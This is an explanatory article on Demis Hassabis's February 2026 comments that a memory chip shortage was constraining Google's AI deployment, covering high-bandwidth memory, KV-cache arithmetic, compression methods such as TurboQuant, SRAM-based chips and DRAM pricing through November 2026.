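# Demis Hassabis's February 2026 warning that a memory chip shortage limits AI

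## What did Hassabis say about memory chips?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the business news channel CNBC that a shortage of memory chips was limiting how widely Google could deploy its AI models and, "a little bit", what its researchers could try out. Business Insider reported the remarks on 20 February. Hassabis spoke that week at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, according to the Korean news report *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

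Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Hassabis co-founded its forerunner, DeepMind, in London in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By the time of the CNBC interview, he was leading Google's AI work. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), published nine days before the Business Insider report, credited him with making ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, declare a "code red". Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that he gave up the chief executive's post in August.

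Hassabis was well placed to know how a chip shortage affects a laboratory. He also ran an organisation whose users were waiting for its products, and a worldwide shortage is a more comfortable explanation for a wait than bad planning. That is no reason to think he was misleading anyone, but the published quotations are one executive's testimony, with no count of missing chips or list of delayed products. They also come from other outlets' reports of the interview, not from a CNBC transcript, so some context may be missing.

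### The hardware he was talking about

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer sets those numbers by running huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting it. During inference, when somebody uses the finished model, the computer works through the parameters to answer a question. Both stages consist mostly of multiplication and addition, on a scale that would overwhelm an ordinary computer processor, so developers use AI accelerators, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

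An accelerator needs memory chips to hold the model's parameters and its intermediate results close by while it calculates. The standard kind is DRAM, the working memory in laptops and phones, which holds data only while the power is on. For AI, manufacturers stack DRAM chips and mount the stacks right beside the processor, so that data moves much faster than it does from ordinary DRAM. These stacks are called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. A single Google TPU 8i accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to SEMICON Taiwan, about eighteen times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

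Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM and nearly all of its HBM. They make both on wafers, thin discs of silicon that a factory patterns with circuits and cuts into chips. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, so making more HBM leaves fewer for other memory. HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the current standard DRAM for computers, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Demand from AI companies can therefore make memory scarce for people who buy phones and laptops.

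It also takes only a little arithmetic to see how a memory shortage turns into a shortage of accelerators. Suppose a company has ordered the processors for 1,000 accelerators of the TPU 8i's type. It needs 288,000 gigabytes of HBM to finish them. If its suppliers deliver 10% less than that, it can complete 900, and the other 100 processors sit in a warehouse, however well designed they are. The company could in principle fit less memory to each one, but that means a different product, with less room for large models and long conversations. (The numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has reported how far short Google's deliveries fell.)

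### What he claimed

Hassabis's starting point was that the supply chain for memory chips is strained. He used the phrase "choke point", which most of the headlines repeated. He had also talked about shortages of high-bandwidth memory a month earlier, in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

Hassabis acknowledged that Google was lucky to design its own chips, which should protect it better than most companies. But he told CNBC that in the end it comes down to "a few suppliers of a few key components", as quoted in India Today's *Google DeepMind chief says AI development could soon reach a choke point* (2026). The distinction is sensible because a company with its own accelerator design doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's GPUs or pay Nvidia's prices. It still has to buy the memory that goes beside the processor, as does Nvidia.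 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* counts the TPU v7, the generation before the 8i, among the "memory-heavy" chips whose growing production pushed up demand for HBM in 2025.

Hassabis's strongest claim was that the shortage was "constraining a lot of deployment". Deployment means making a finished model available to users, so this claim is about inference. Each extra user needs accelerator time, and a provider without enough accelerators has to launch features later or in fewer countries, cap how many questions each customer may ask, or serve a smaller, cheaper model. The published quotations don't show which of these Google was doing, but Hassabis was clearly describing a substantial limit already in force.

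Hassabis was much more guarded about research, saying the shortage constrained it too, but only "a little bit". He said you need "a lot of chips" to "experiment on new ideas at a big enough scale" to find out whether they work. A change to the training method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. Researchers therefore start small and repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes, and each step up occupies more accelerators for longer. A laboratory with too few accelerators has to leave more ideas untested, or test them at a size where the result is hard to trust.

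Hassabis spoke of "chips" in that explanation, which most naturally means accelerators in general. Memory therefore affects research in two steps. Too little memory means fewer finished accelerators, and fewer accelerators mean fewer large experiments. The first step is nearly automatic, as the warehouse example shows. The second depends on how a company chooses to divide its accelerators between customers and researchers. It can protect its researchers by letting customers wait. That would fit the difference between "a lot" and "a little bit", although nothing in the published quotations shows that Hassabis had this in mind.

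The gap Hassabis described is the most informative part of the interview, because he could easily have claimed that the shortage was holding back research just as badly.

### What reporters added

Some of the coverage added details that Hassabis does not seem to have given, such as the names of the memory makers. In the published quotations, he refers to "a few suppliers of a few key components" without naming Samsung, Micron or any other company. It is a fair guess that he meant those two and SK Hynix, since hardly anybody else sells HBM, but the plural "key components" may well cover more than memory.

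One account of the interview mentions a forecast that human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), will arrive by 2030. It says Hassabis had "previously predicted" this, which marks the forecast as background that the reporter supplied. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) quoted him as telling the New Delhi summit on 18 February that AGI could be "on the horizon in five to eight years", which works out at 2031 to 2034. In the quotations from CNBC, Hassabis does not connect the memory shortage to a date for AGI, though a reader who sees both in the same article may conclude that he did.

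India Today's report, published on 21 February, is a milder case. It uses real quotations from Hassabis but moves the problem into the future and makes it much worse. The headline describes AI development reaching a choke point "soon", and the text says the shortage "could become a major bottleneck", whereas Hassabis was talking about the present. The article also says he believes that rapid growth in AI "could come to a standstill" because of memory. None of his quoted words suggest a standstill, and "a little bit" suggests the opposite. The article also includes relevant material that did not come from Hassabis, namely a link between the shortage and rising smartphone prices, and an earlier remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that AI researchers want "the most chips possible".

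*DeepMind CEO Identifies Critical Hardware Bottleneck Threatening AI Scaling* (2026), an article dated 20 February on a website that promotes AI tools, goes much further. According to the article, Hassabis identifies memory as the "single most critical" choke point for AI and urges the industry to shift its attention from computing power to HBM. The article also attributes several polished speeches to him. In one, he describes a "bifurcation in the market" between companies that can secure memory contracts and those that can't. In another, he warns that limits on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read and write its memory, are "capping the cognitive depth of these models".

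There are good reasons to disbelieve all of this. None of these statements appear in India Today's report of the same interview. They also clash with the modest claim about research that Hassabis is known to have made. Somebody who thinks the shortage is capping the cognitive depth of AI models would hardly describe its effect on research as "a little bit". The article also gets easily checked details wrong. It cites Gemini 2.0 Flash as an example of Google's unprecedented capabilities, though India Today named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the company's newest model that same week. It lists TSMC among the companies shifting production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but TSMC is a Taiwanese manufacturer of logic chips (the kind that calculate) and doesn't make DRAM. The claim that the shortage could delay AGI is the article's own, not a quote from Hassabis, and the article supports it with a "consensus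 among experts" without naming any.

The one-sentence summary at the foot of the same page is roughly right, and the problems came from expanding it into an article. In the summary, Hassabis tells CNBC that a constrained supply chain is limiting deployment and research, even for Google, which has its own TPUs.

The phrase "single most critical" is the most misleading because it ranks memory above every other constraint. An AI company also needs electricity, buildings, logic chips and the factory capacity to join processors to their memory, and any of these can run short. Calling memory the tightest limit implies that more memory would help more than a greater supply of anything else. Hassabis may have believed that in February 2026, but his published remarks to CNBC establish only that memory was scarce and that the shortage affected Google's users more than its researchers.

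## Why do AI chips need so much fast memory, and can they use less?

A company that can't buy enough memory chips can try to use fewer. How far Google could cut back depends on what its accelerators use the memory for, and most of that can be worked out from the published specifications.

### How HBM is built

An HBM stack has a control chip at the bottom and up to sixteen DRAM chips on top. Thousands of vertical connections run through the silicon to link the layers. Several stacks usually sit with the processor on a sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Silicon can carry much finer wires than a circuit board, so thousands fit side by side over a distance of a few millimetres.

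Those extra wires account for the speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, with a module of ordinary DDR5. Both carry 6.4 billion bits a second on each data line. The module has 64 data lines and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, while the stack has 2,048 lines and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, 32 times as much. The stack holds less than the module (48 gigabytes against 64), and its DRAM isn't especially fast. Because the data travels only a short distance, the stack also moves about ten times as much data per watt.

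But tall stacks are hard to make. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, found that a gigabyte of HBM became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, while the price of a gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. By Ma and Patterson's count, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

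### Why writing an answer is mostly reading

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

During prefill, the accelerator can fetch a parameter from HBM once and apply it to every token in the prompt. During decode, it has to fetch the parameter again for each new token, because the processor has far too little memory of its own to hold all the parameters. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

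Google's Ironwood, the TPU generation before the 8i, is a good worked example because its specifications are public. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 192 gibibytes (206 gigabytes) of HBM, a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes a second, and a peak of 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, would occupy 70 gigabytes.

For a single user, the accelerator has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce each token. At 7,380 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about 105 tokens a second. Each token also takes 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The arithmetic units could do that about 33,000 times a second, so they are idle more than 99% of the time while data is read from memory.

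(There is a partial way round the 105. A small, fast model can guess several tokens ahead, and the large model can then check all the guesses in one read. The gain depends on how often the guesses are right.)

The usual remedy is batching, in which the accelerator serves many requests together and uses each parameter for all of them before fetching the next. Dividing 33,000 by 105 shows that roughly 310 requests have to share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, expresses the same idea with a standard formula, the roofline model:

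achievable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

Ironwood spends equal time computing and moving data from memory when it performs about 625 operations per byte. Serving a single user of the example model takes only two operations per byte. Even in less extreme cases, a chip can lose much of its speed. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model*, a guide from Google DeepMind, warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily manage only a tenth of that if it is busy moving parameters.

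Google easily gets 310 simultaneous requests. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal technical notes, estimates that one rack of current accelerators runs economically with a batch of about 2,000 requests and produces some 128,000 tokens a second, which would be about a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide traffic. If accelerators had to store and read only parameters, a provider of Google's size could keep their arithmetic units busy.

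### What each conversation adds

The accelerator also stores data for each conversation. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with every earlier token, which requires two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them for each new token would be very slow, so the accelerator keeps them in the KV cache. Users who share a model share its parameters, but as imec's *What is your GPU* points out, each sequence in the batch has its own cache.

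The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because the cache holds both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation. Heads are the parts of a layer that compare tokens in parallel, and head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. The result is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token.

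A conversation that includes a long report or a lot of computer code can easily reach 100,000 tokens, and its cache then takes up 33 gigabytes. *KV cache offload cost model* gives about 42 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which is the same rate. An Ironwood that already holds the 70-gigabyte model has 136 gigabytes left, enough for four such conversations. The calculation based on the parameters alone called for 310.

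The accelerator has to read the caches as well as store them. With four of these conversations in memory, it reads about 200 gigabytes per step, which limits it to 37 steps a second and 147 tokens a second in total. Bandwidth can be the limit even when conversations are short. Ironwood needs about 30 millionths of a second for one token's arithmetic. In that time its HBM can deliver 0.22 gigabytes, which is the cache of a conversation about 700 tokens long. Once the average conversation is longer than that, roughly a page of text, adding users cannot make arithmetic the limit, because each one adds more reading time than calculating time. The figure of 310 was therefore optimistic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes more generally that the part of decode that uses the cache stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

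In practice, providers spread a model over several accelerators, which leaves slightly more room for conversations on each one because they need to store the parameters only once. Eight Ironwoods hold 48 of the long conversations, or six each. Adding more accelerators barely raises the number per accelerator, since the caches of six conversations would fill an Ironwood even if it stored no parameters.

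Most of the recent trends in AI make the cache bigger. Ma and Patterson list reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, as well as longer documents, images and video, and systems that look up background material for each question. The one exception on their list is diffusion, which drafts all the tokens at once and then refines them. Diffusion needs more arithmetic instead, which they consider relatively easy to supply.

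Google's chip designs suggest that its engineers see the problem the same way. Google split its eighth-generation TPU into a training chip, the 8t, and an inference chip, the 8i. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the 8i has a third more HBM than the 8t (288 gigabytes against 216) and about a third more bandwidth, but is a fifth slower at arithmetic. Google probably wouldn't have put more HBM on the inference chip if it could serve its users with less.

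### Training needs room more than speed

Training resembles prefill in that the accelerator processes many tokens at once, so it does many calculations each time it reads a parameter. Bandwidth is therefore less of a problem, and the main difficulty is the amount of data to store.

In a common training set-up, each parameter needs 16 bytes of memory. Two hold the working copy and two hold the gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower the parameter. Another four hold a more precise copy, so that rounding doesn't erase very small adjustments. The last eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which set the size of the next adjustment. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which takes six Ironwoods to hold. The accelerators also need memory for activations, the intermediate results they keep from each pass to calculate the gradients.

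Developers can move some of this out of HBM. Google Cloud suggests using the host computer's main memory for activations or for the running averages, though the connection to it is much slower. But main memory is also DRAM and comes mostly from the same three manufacturers, so moving data there eases a shortage of HBM while adding to a shortage of other DRAM. A standard Ironwood machine with four TPUs already has 960 gigabytes of main memory, more than the 825 gigabytes of HBM on the TPUs.

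### Shrinking the KV cache

In inference, the cache looks like the best place to save memory. Google's well-known TurboQuant method rounds the numbers in the cache so that each takes up about 3 bits instead of 16.

Crude rounding damages a model because a few of the numbers are often much larger than the others, and rounding levels spaced widely enough to cover them are too coarse for the rest. TurboQuant addresses this without retraining the model. It first rotates each list of numbers at random, which spreads any large values evenly over the whole list. The numbers then follow a known, roughly bell-shaped distribution whatever the text is about, so the program can use rounding levels calculated in advance. Rounding would still skew the comparisons between tokens slightly in one direction, so one version of the method reserves one bit per number to correct for that.

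Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *TurboQuant* on two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a set of tasks involving long documents, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.06 with its full 16-bit cache, the same 50.06 with 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits. Those settings make the cache 4.6 and 6.4 times smaller. At 2.5 bits, the summarising score fell most, from 26.55 to 24.80. In another test, the model had to find one planted sentence in a text of up to 104,000 tokens, and it did as well with a quarter of the cache memory as with all of it. This is good evidence that the method works on small models, but the experiments don't show whether it would work without lowering quality on a model the size of Gemini.

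Google Research publicised the method on 24 March 2026. In the announcement, also titled *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported a cache "at least 6x" smaller and a speed-up of up to eight times. The sixfold cut applies only to the cache, and the eightfold speed-up applies only to one step of the calculation, the comparison between tokens. The speed-up was measured against a cache of 32-bit numbers, twice the usual size. Some of the press overstated these results. Network World's *Google Research touts memory-compression breakthrough for AI processing*, for example, described a sixfold cut in "an AI model's memory use" that makes the model eight times faster.

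In the Ironwood example, with four long conversations, the cache takes up nearly two thirds of the memory in use, which is about as favourable a case as TurboQuant could have. Compressing the cache to 3.5 bits per value cuts the total from 201 gigabytes to 99, a saving of about half rather than five sixths. A user with a short prompt gains almost nothing, because the accelerator still reads 70 gigabytes of parameters for every token. TurboQuant doesn't help with training, which doesn't build up this kind of cache.

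Shares in Micron fell 3%, Western Digital 4.7% and SanDisk 5.7% within hours of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Quartz reported falls of nearly 5% for Samsung, 6% for SK Hynix and almost 6% for Kioxia. These falls don't look like a careful estimate of future memory demand. The paper had been public since April 2025. SanDisk and Kioxia make flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off, and although a provider may store idle caches there, the caches in active use are held in HBM. Network World added that Micron's shares went from $467 in mid-March to $366, but mid-March was before the announcement, and the whole market was weak at the time.

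Rounding can't go much further either. Zandieh and colleagues proved that, for the hardest inputs, the smallest achievable average squared error quadruples with each bit removed, and that TurboQuant's error is already within a factor of about 2.7 of that minimum. A bigger saving requires a different model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed its models to store one compressed summary per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. Akash Network quotes the company's report that this shrank the cache by 93.3% compared with its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 70B needs 4.7 times as much cache per token as DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 is 9.5 times as large. But developers have to build this design in before training, so it doesn't help models already in service.

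### Smaller parameters and sparse models

Developers can round the parameters as well. The example above already includes one such saving, because it stores each parameter in one byte where Llama's developers used two. Going down to half a byte would shrink the model to 35 gigabytes and raise a single user's top speed from 105 to about 211 tokens a second. Combined with a compressed cache, the effect on one Ironwood looks like this:

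| | Parameters | Cache per 100,000-token conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit parameters, 16-bit cache | 70 GB | 33 GB | 4 |
| 8-bit parameters, 3.5-bit cache | 70 GB | 7 GB | 18 |
| 4-bit parameters, 16-bit cache | 35 GB | 33 GB | 5 |
| 4-bit parameters, 3.5-bit cache | 35 GB | 7 GB | 23 |

In theory, software alone can fit nearly six times as many long conversations in the same memory, which would more than make up for a modest shortfall in deliveries. But a company that already rounds its parameters and compresses its cache can't get the same saving again, and only Google knows how much of this it was doing with Gemini in February 2026. The table also assumes that the model works just as well at 4 bits, and whether it does varies from model to model.

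Smaller numbers also leave the basic imbalance between reading memory and doing arithmetic unchanged, because they speed up both. Ironwood's peak speed is 2,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exactly twice that on 8-bit ones, so it still takes about 310 requests to balance the two, before counting the cache. In training, 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter are there because the calculation needs more accuracy, so shrinking the working copy saves little.

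Sparse models make a different saving, in the arithmetic done on each token. Their designers divide much of the network into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer divided this way has 256 experts, and each token passes through eight of them, plus one more that all tokens share. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so it does roughly half as much arithmetic per token as the 70-billion-parameter model, despite being much larger.

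This saves arithmetic but takes more memory, and memory is the one in short supply. All 671 billion parameters have to be in HBM because any of them may be needed next, and at one byte each they fill the memory of more than three Ironwoods. A lone user benefits because the accelerator reads only the experts it needs, but a busy service benefits much less. If each token's eight experts were chosen at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts, so the accelerator would read almost the whole model. Ma and Patterson therefore consider sparse models helpful for training but a burden for inference. *FengHuang* adds that these models are also pushing prefill towards being limited by memory, because each expert processes only a fraction of the prompt.

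### Chips that carry their own memory

Processors also have some memory, called SRAM, on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is extremely fast, but it typically needs six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. An accelerator that kept everything in SRAM would need no HBM, so its owner wouldn't have to wait for HBM makers to supply it.

Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, built their businesses on this idea. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Nvidia nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology for $20 billion. In August 2026 it announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 Groq chips. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) calls the chip "HBM-free".

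NVIDIA lists 150 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each chip in the rack, about twenty times Ironwood's, but only 500 megabytes of SRAM, about a four-hundredth of Ironwood's HBM. The 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 of the 256 chips. The remaining SRAM would hold one 100,000-token conversation, but not two.

Nvidia's solution is to pair the Groq chips with GPUs. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia said that its Rubin GPUs process the prompt and do the part of decode that uses the KV cache, while the Groq chips handle most of the rest, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026). The Rubin GPUs have HBM, so the system that customers buy still contains it, even though the Groq chips do not. Each Groq rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5.

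The benchmark Nvidia published with the launch measures speed for individual users. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on the system with 100,000 tokens of context and recorded 3,400 tokens a second, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that Nvidia's figure came from a private test service and the others from public services with real customers. ServeTheHome observes that the system's overall efficiency drops as the Groq chips take on more of the work, which matters more in a shortage. GPUs remain the better choice for companies that want to produce as many tokens as possible and don't mind if each user waits a little, which usually includes providers short of capacity.

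Cerebras has done the same. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced in July that Cerebras's giant chip would work alongside AMD's accelerators to generate tokens.

A start-up called Taalas got closer to doing without separate memory chips. Its HC1 chip, released in February 2026, has the parameters of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently built into its circuits. According to AnySilicon, it keeps the KV cache in SRAM and uses neither HBM nor external DRAM. Taalas says it generates 17,000 tokens a second per user. But the model is small, and replacing it requires a new chip. The cache is also an obstacle, because by the formula above, 100,000 tokens would need 13 gigabytes with this model's 32 layers, far more SRAM than fits on one ordinary chip. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's GPUs.

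Google has considered something similar. In July, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that the company was developing a chip around the design of Gemini. Staff expected it to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, though the chip doesn't exist yet. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* adds that an earlier version would have had Gemini's parameters built in, as Taalas's chip does, but Google dropped it because it would go out of date too quickly. According to the same article, the current version fixes only the model's structure and leaves the parameters replaceable. It could arrive in 2028 at the earliest, in smaller numbers than TPUs. Replaceable parameters have to be stored in some kind of memory, and neither report suggests that the chip would do without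 HBM. The expected savings are in electricity and data movement.

Google's newest inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the 8t, and 40% more HBM than Ironwood. *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that Google's engineers chose the amount of SRAM to suit the KV caches of reasoning models. For the Llama model above, 384 megabytes would hold the cache of fewer than 1,200 tokens, so presumably either Gemini needs much less cache per token or Google spreads each cache over many chips.

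Ma and Patterson favour another substitute, High Bandwidth Flash, in which manufacturers would stack flash chips the way they now stack DRAM. One stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and deliver data just as fast. Flash wears out if a computer keeps writing to it, and each read takes microseconds to begin. It could therefore hold parameters, which don't change during inference, but not a cache that grows with every token. Storing parameters in flash would greatly reduce the need for HBM, and Ma and Patterson mention easing the memory shortage as a benefit. They present it as a direction for research, though, so it could not relieve the shortage in 2026.

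### Would a saving reduce demand?

If these methods together halved the memory an average answer takes up, Google would buy less memory only as long as people asked for fewer than twice as many answers. If cheaper answers led them to ask for more than that, total demand would rise. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had made coal worth using in more places. Economists now call this increase in use a rebound effect.

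The argument is plausible for AI because many more uses would become practical at a lower price. A provider that compresses its cache can serve more customers from the same accelerators, but it can also offer each customer a conversation four times as long, or let a model reason for longer before it answers. Most of the trends Ma and Patterson list involve developers using memory in this way.

The history of Google's TPU chips suggests the same thing. The v5p had 95 gibibytes of HBM and ran no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Ironwood runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which encourages developers to store their parameters in half the space, yet Google still gave it twice as much HBM as the v5p. Models were also growing for other reasons, so this shows only that the saving didn't outweigh the growth, not that it caused any of it.

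Four months after TurboQuant was announced, The Information was still describing a shortage of computing capacity at Google so severe that the company's cloud business had turned customers away. If the method had made memory plentiful, Google should have been the first to see the effect. But it is unclear from the report whether Google was using TurboQuant for Gemini by then, and capacity depends on more than memory. Measuring a rebound properly would require knowing how much usage rose when a provider's costs fell and nothing else changed, and no published figures come close to showing that.

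The strength of the rebound may not matter much in 2026. A company that is turning customers away can use any memory it frees to serve more of them, but it still buys every HBM stack it can get. Its orders would start to fall only once no customers were waiting.

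## Why could memory makers not meet demand, and how long will that last?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. When AI companies wanted more memory than these three could deliver, there were almost no other suppliers. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of all memory output in 2026.

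### What HBM costs in other memory

In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that HBM needed roughly three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expected this to rise to nearly four times with HBM4. HBM needs more wafers partly because its vertical connections take up room on every chip, and partly because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack.

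Making more HBM therefore shrinks the world's total supply of memory. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month, all for ordinary DRAM, and switches 10,000 of them to HBM. It loses 10% of its bits and gets back a third of those bits as HBM, so its total output falls by almost 7%.

Demand was rising for both HBM and ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 50% more HBM than its predecessor, the original Blackwell. Each central processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, up from 512 in the previous generation. Chiam and colleagues also expected cloud companies to start replacing ageing ordinary servers, which need DRAM too.

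The obvious source of spare wafers was consumer electronics, since people buy fewer phones and laptops when memory makes them more expensive. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 27,700 million gigabits, or 7% of the year's DRAM demand. That is nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM, so it might seem that a bad year for phones could almost double the supply of HBM.

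But those are bits of ordinary DRAM. At three to one, the same wafers would yield only about 27% of the year's HBM demand, and at four to one only 20%. Even 27% would be enough for about four million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, if there were enough logic chips to go with it. A 25% fall was also well beyond SemiAnalysis's main forecast of 10–15%. With a 10% fall, the freed wafers would cover about 11% of HBM demand at three to one, and Samsung had probably already counted on a fall of that size when it planned its production.

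(The same figures imply that HBM made up only about 9% of all the DRAM bits that customers wanted in 2026. Meeting that demand would have taken around 22% of the wafers at three to one, or 28% at four to one.)

### When ordinary DRAM became the better business

For years, makers could earn more by shifting wafers to HBM. Chiam and colleagues pointed out in March that this advantage had largely disappeared. Makers had already agreed their HBM prices for 2026, while ordinary DRAM kept getting more expensive, so profit margins on DRAM had come close to those on contracted HBM and in some cases passed them. A buyer who wanted extra HBM would probably have to pay more than the contract price.

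SK Hynix's October results support this. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company had settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027, which would considerably narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). A higher HBM price can narrow that gap only if ordinary DRAM is more profitable.

Published prices give a rough idea of how much more ordinary DRAM earns per wafer than HBM4. The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). On 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, or $3.77 per gigabit, on the spot market, where traders sell memory for immediate delivery, according to 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. Since HBM4 needs nearly four times the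 wafer capacity per gigabit, even at $5.50 it brings in only as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM would at about $1.40 per gigabit.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because large customers negotiate their own prices and probably pay less than the spot price. But they would have to pay less than half the spot price before HBM brought in more money, and HBM also costs more to stack and test. Makers presumably keep producing HBM because they have signed contracts and the companies that buy it are also their biggest customers for server memory.

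The shortage of HBM in 2026 was partly a matter of price. AI companies could have gotten somewhat more of it by outbidding other memory buyers, but that would have worsened the shortage of ordinary DRAM, which their own servers also need.

### Prices and contracts up to November 2026

Prices started to climb in September 2025. Micron raised its prices by 30% that month, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary. DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of supply in July to three weeks by early December. Micron then announced that it would wind down Crucial, its consumer memory brand. By February 2026, the spot price of DDR5 had risen 600% in six months.

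Makers sell most memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with large buyers, often every quarter. These prices rose more slowly but also reached very high levels. According to GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*, the consultancy Deloitte found that the price of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected memory prices to rise fourfold over the whole year.

Price increases were getting smaller by November. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then 5–10% and 3–8% in the first two quarters of 2027, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of that year than a year earlier. Spot prices had begun to slip, with DDR5 down 0.7% and the older DDR4 down 1% on 27 November, but a one-day fall that small means little. Two days later, Pritchard (2026) reported in *RAM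 Prices in 2027* that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit averaged about $675 in American shops and that its price was still rising.

The makers' profits were just as unusual. In the third quarter, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion (Xinhua, 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*). Its margin was 72%, even though it includes businesses other than memory.

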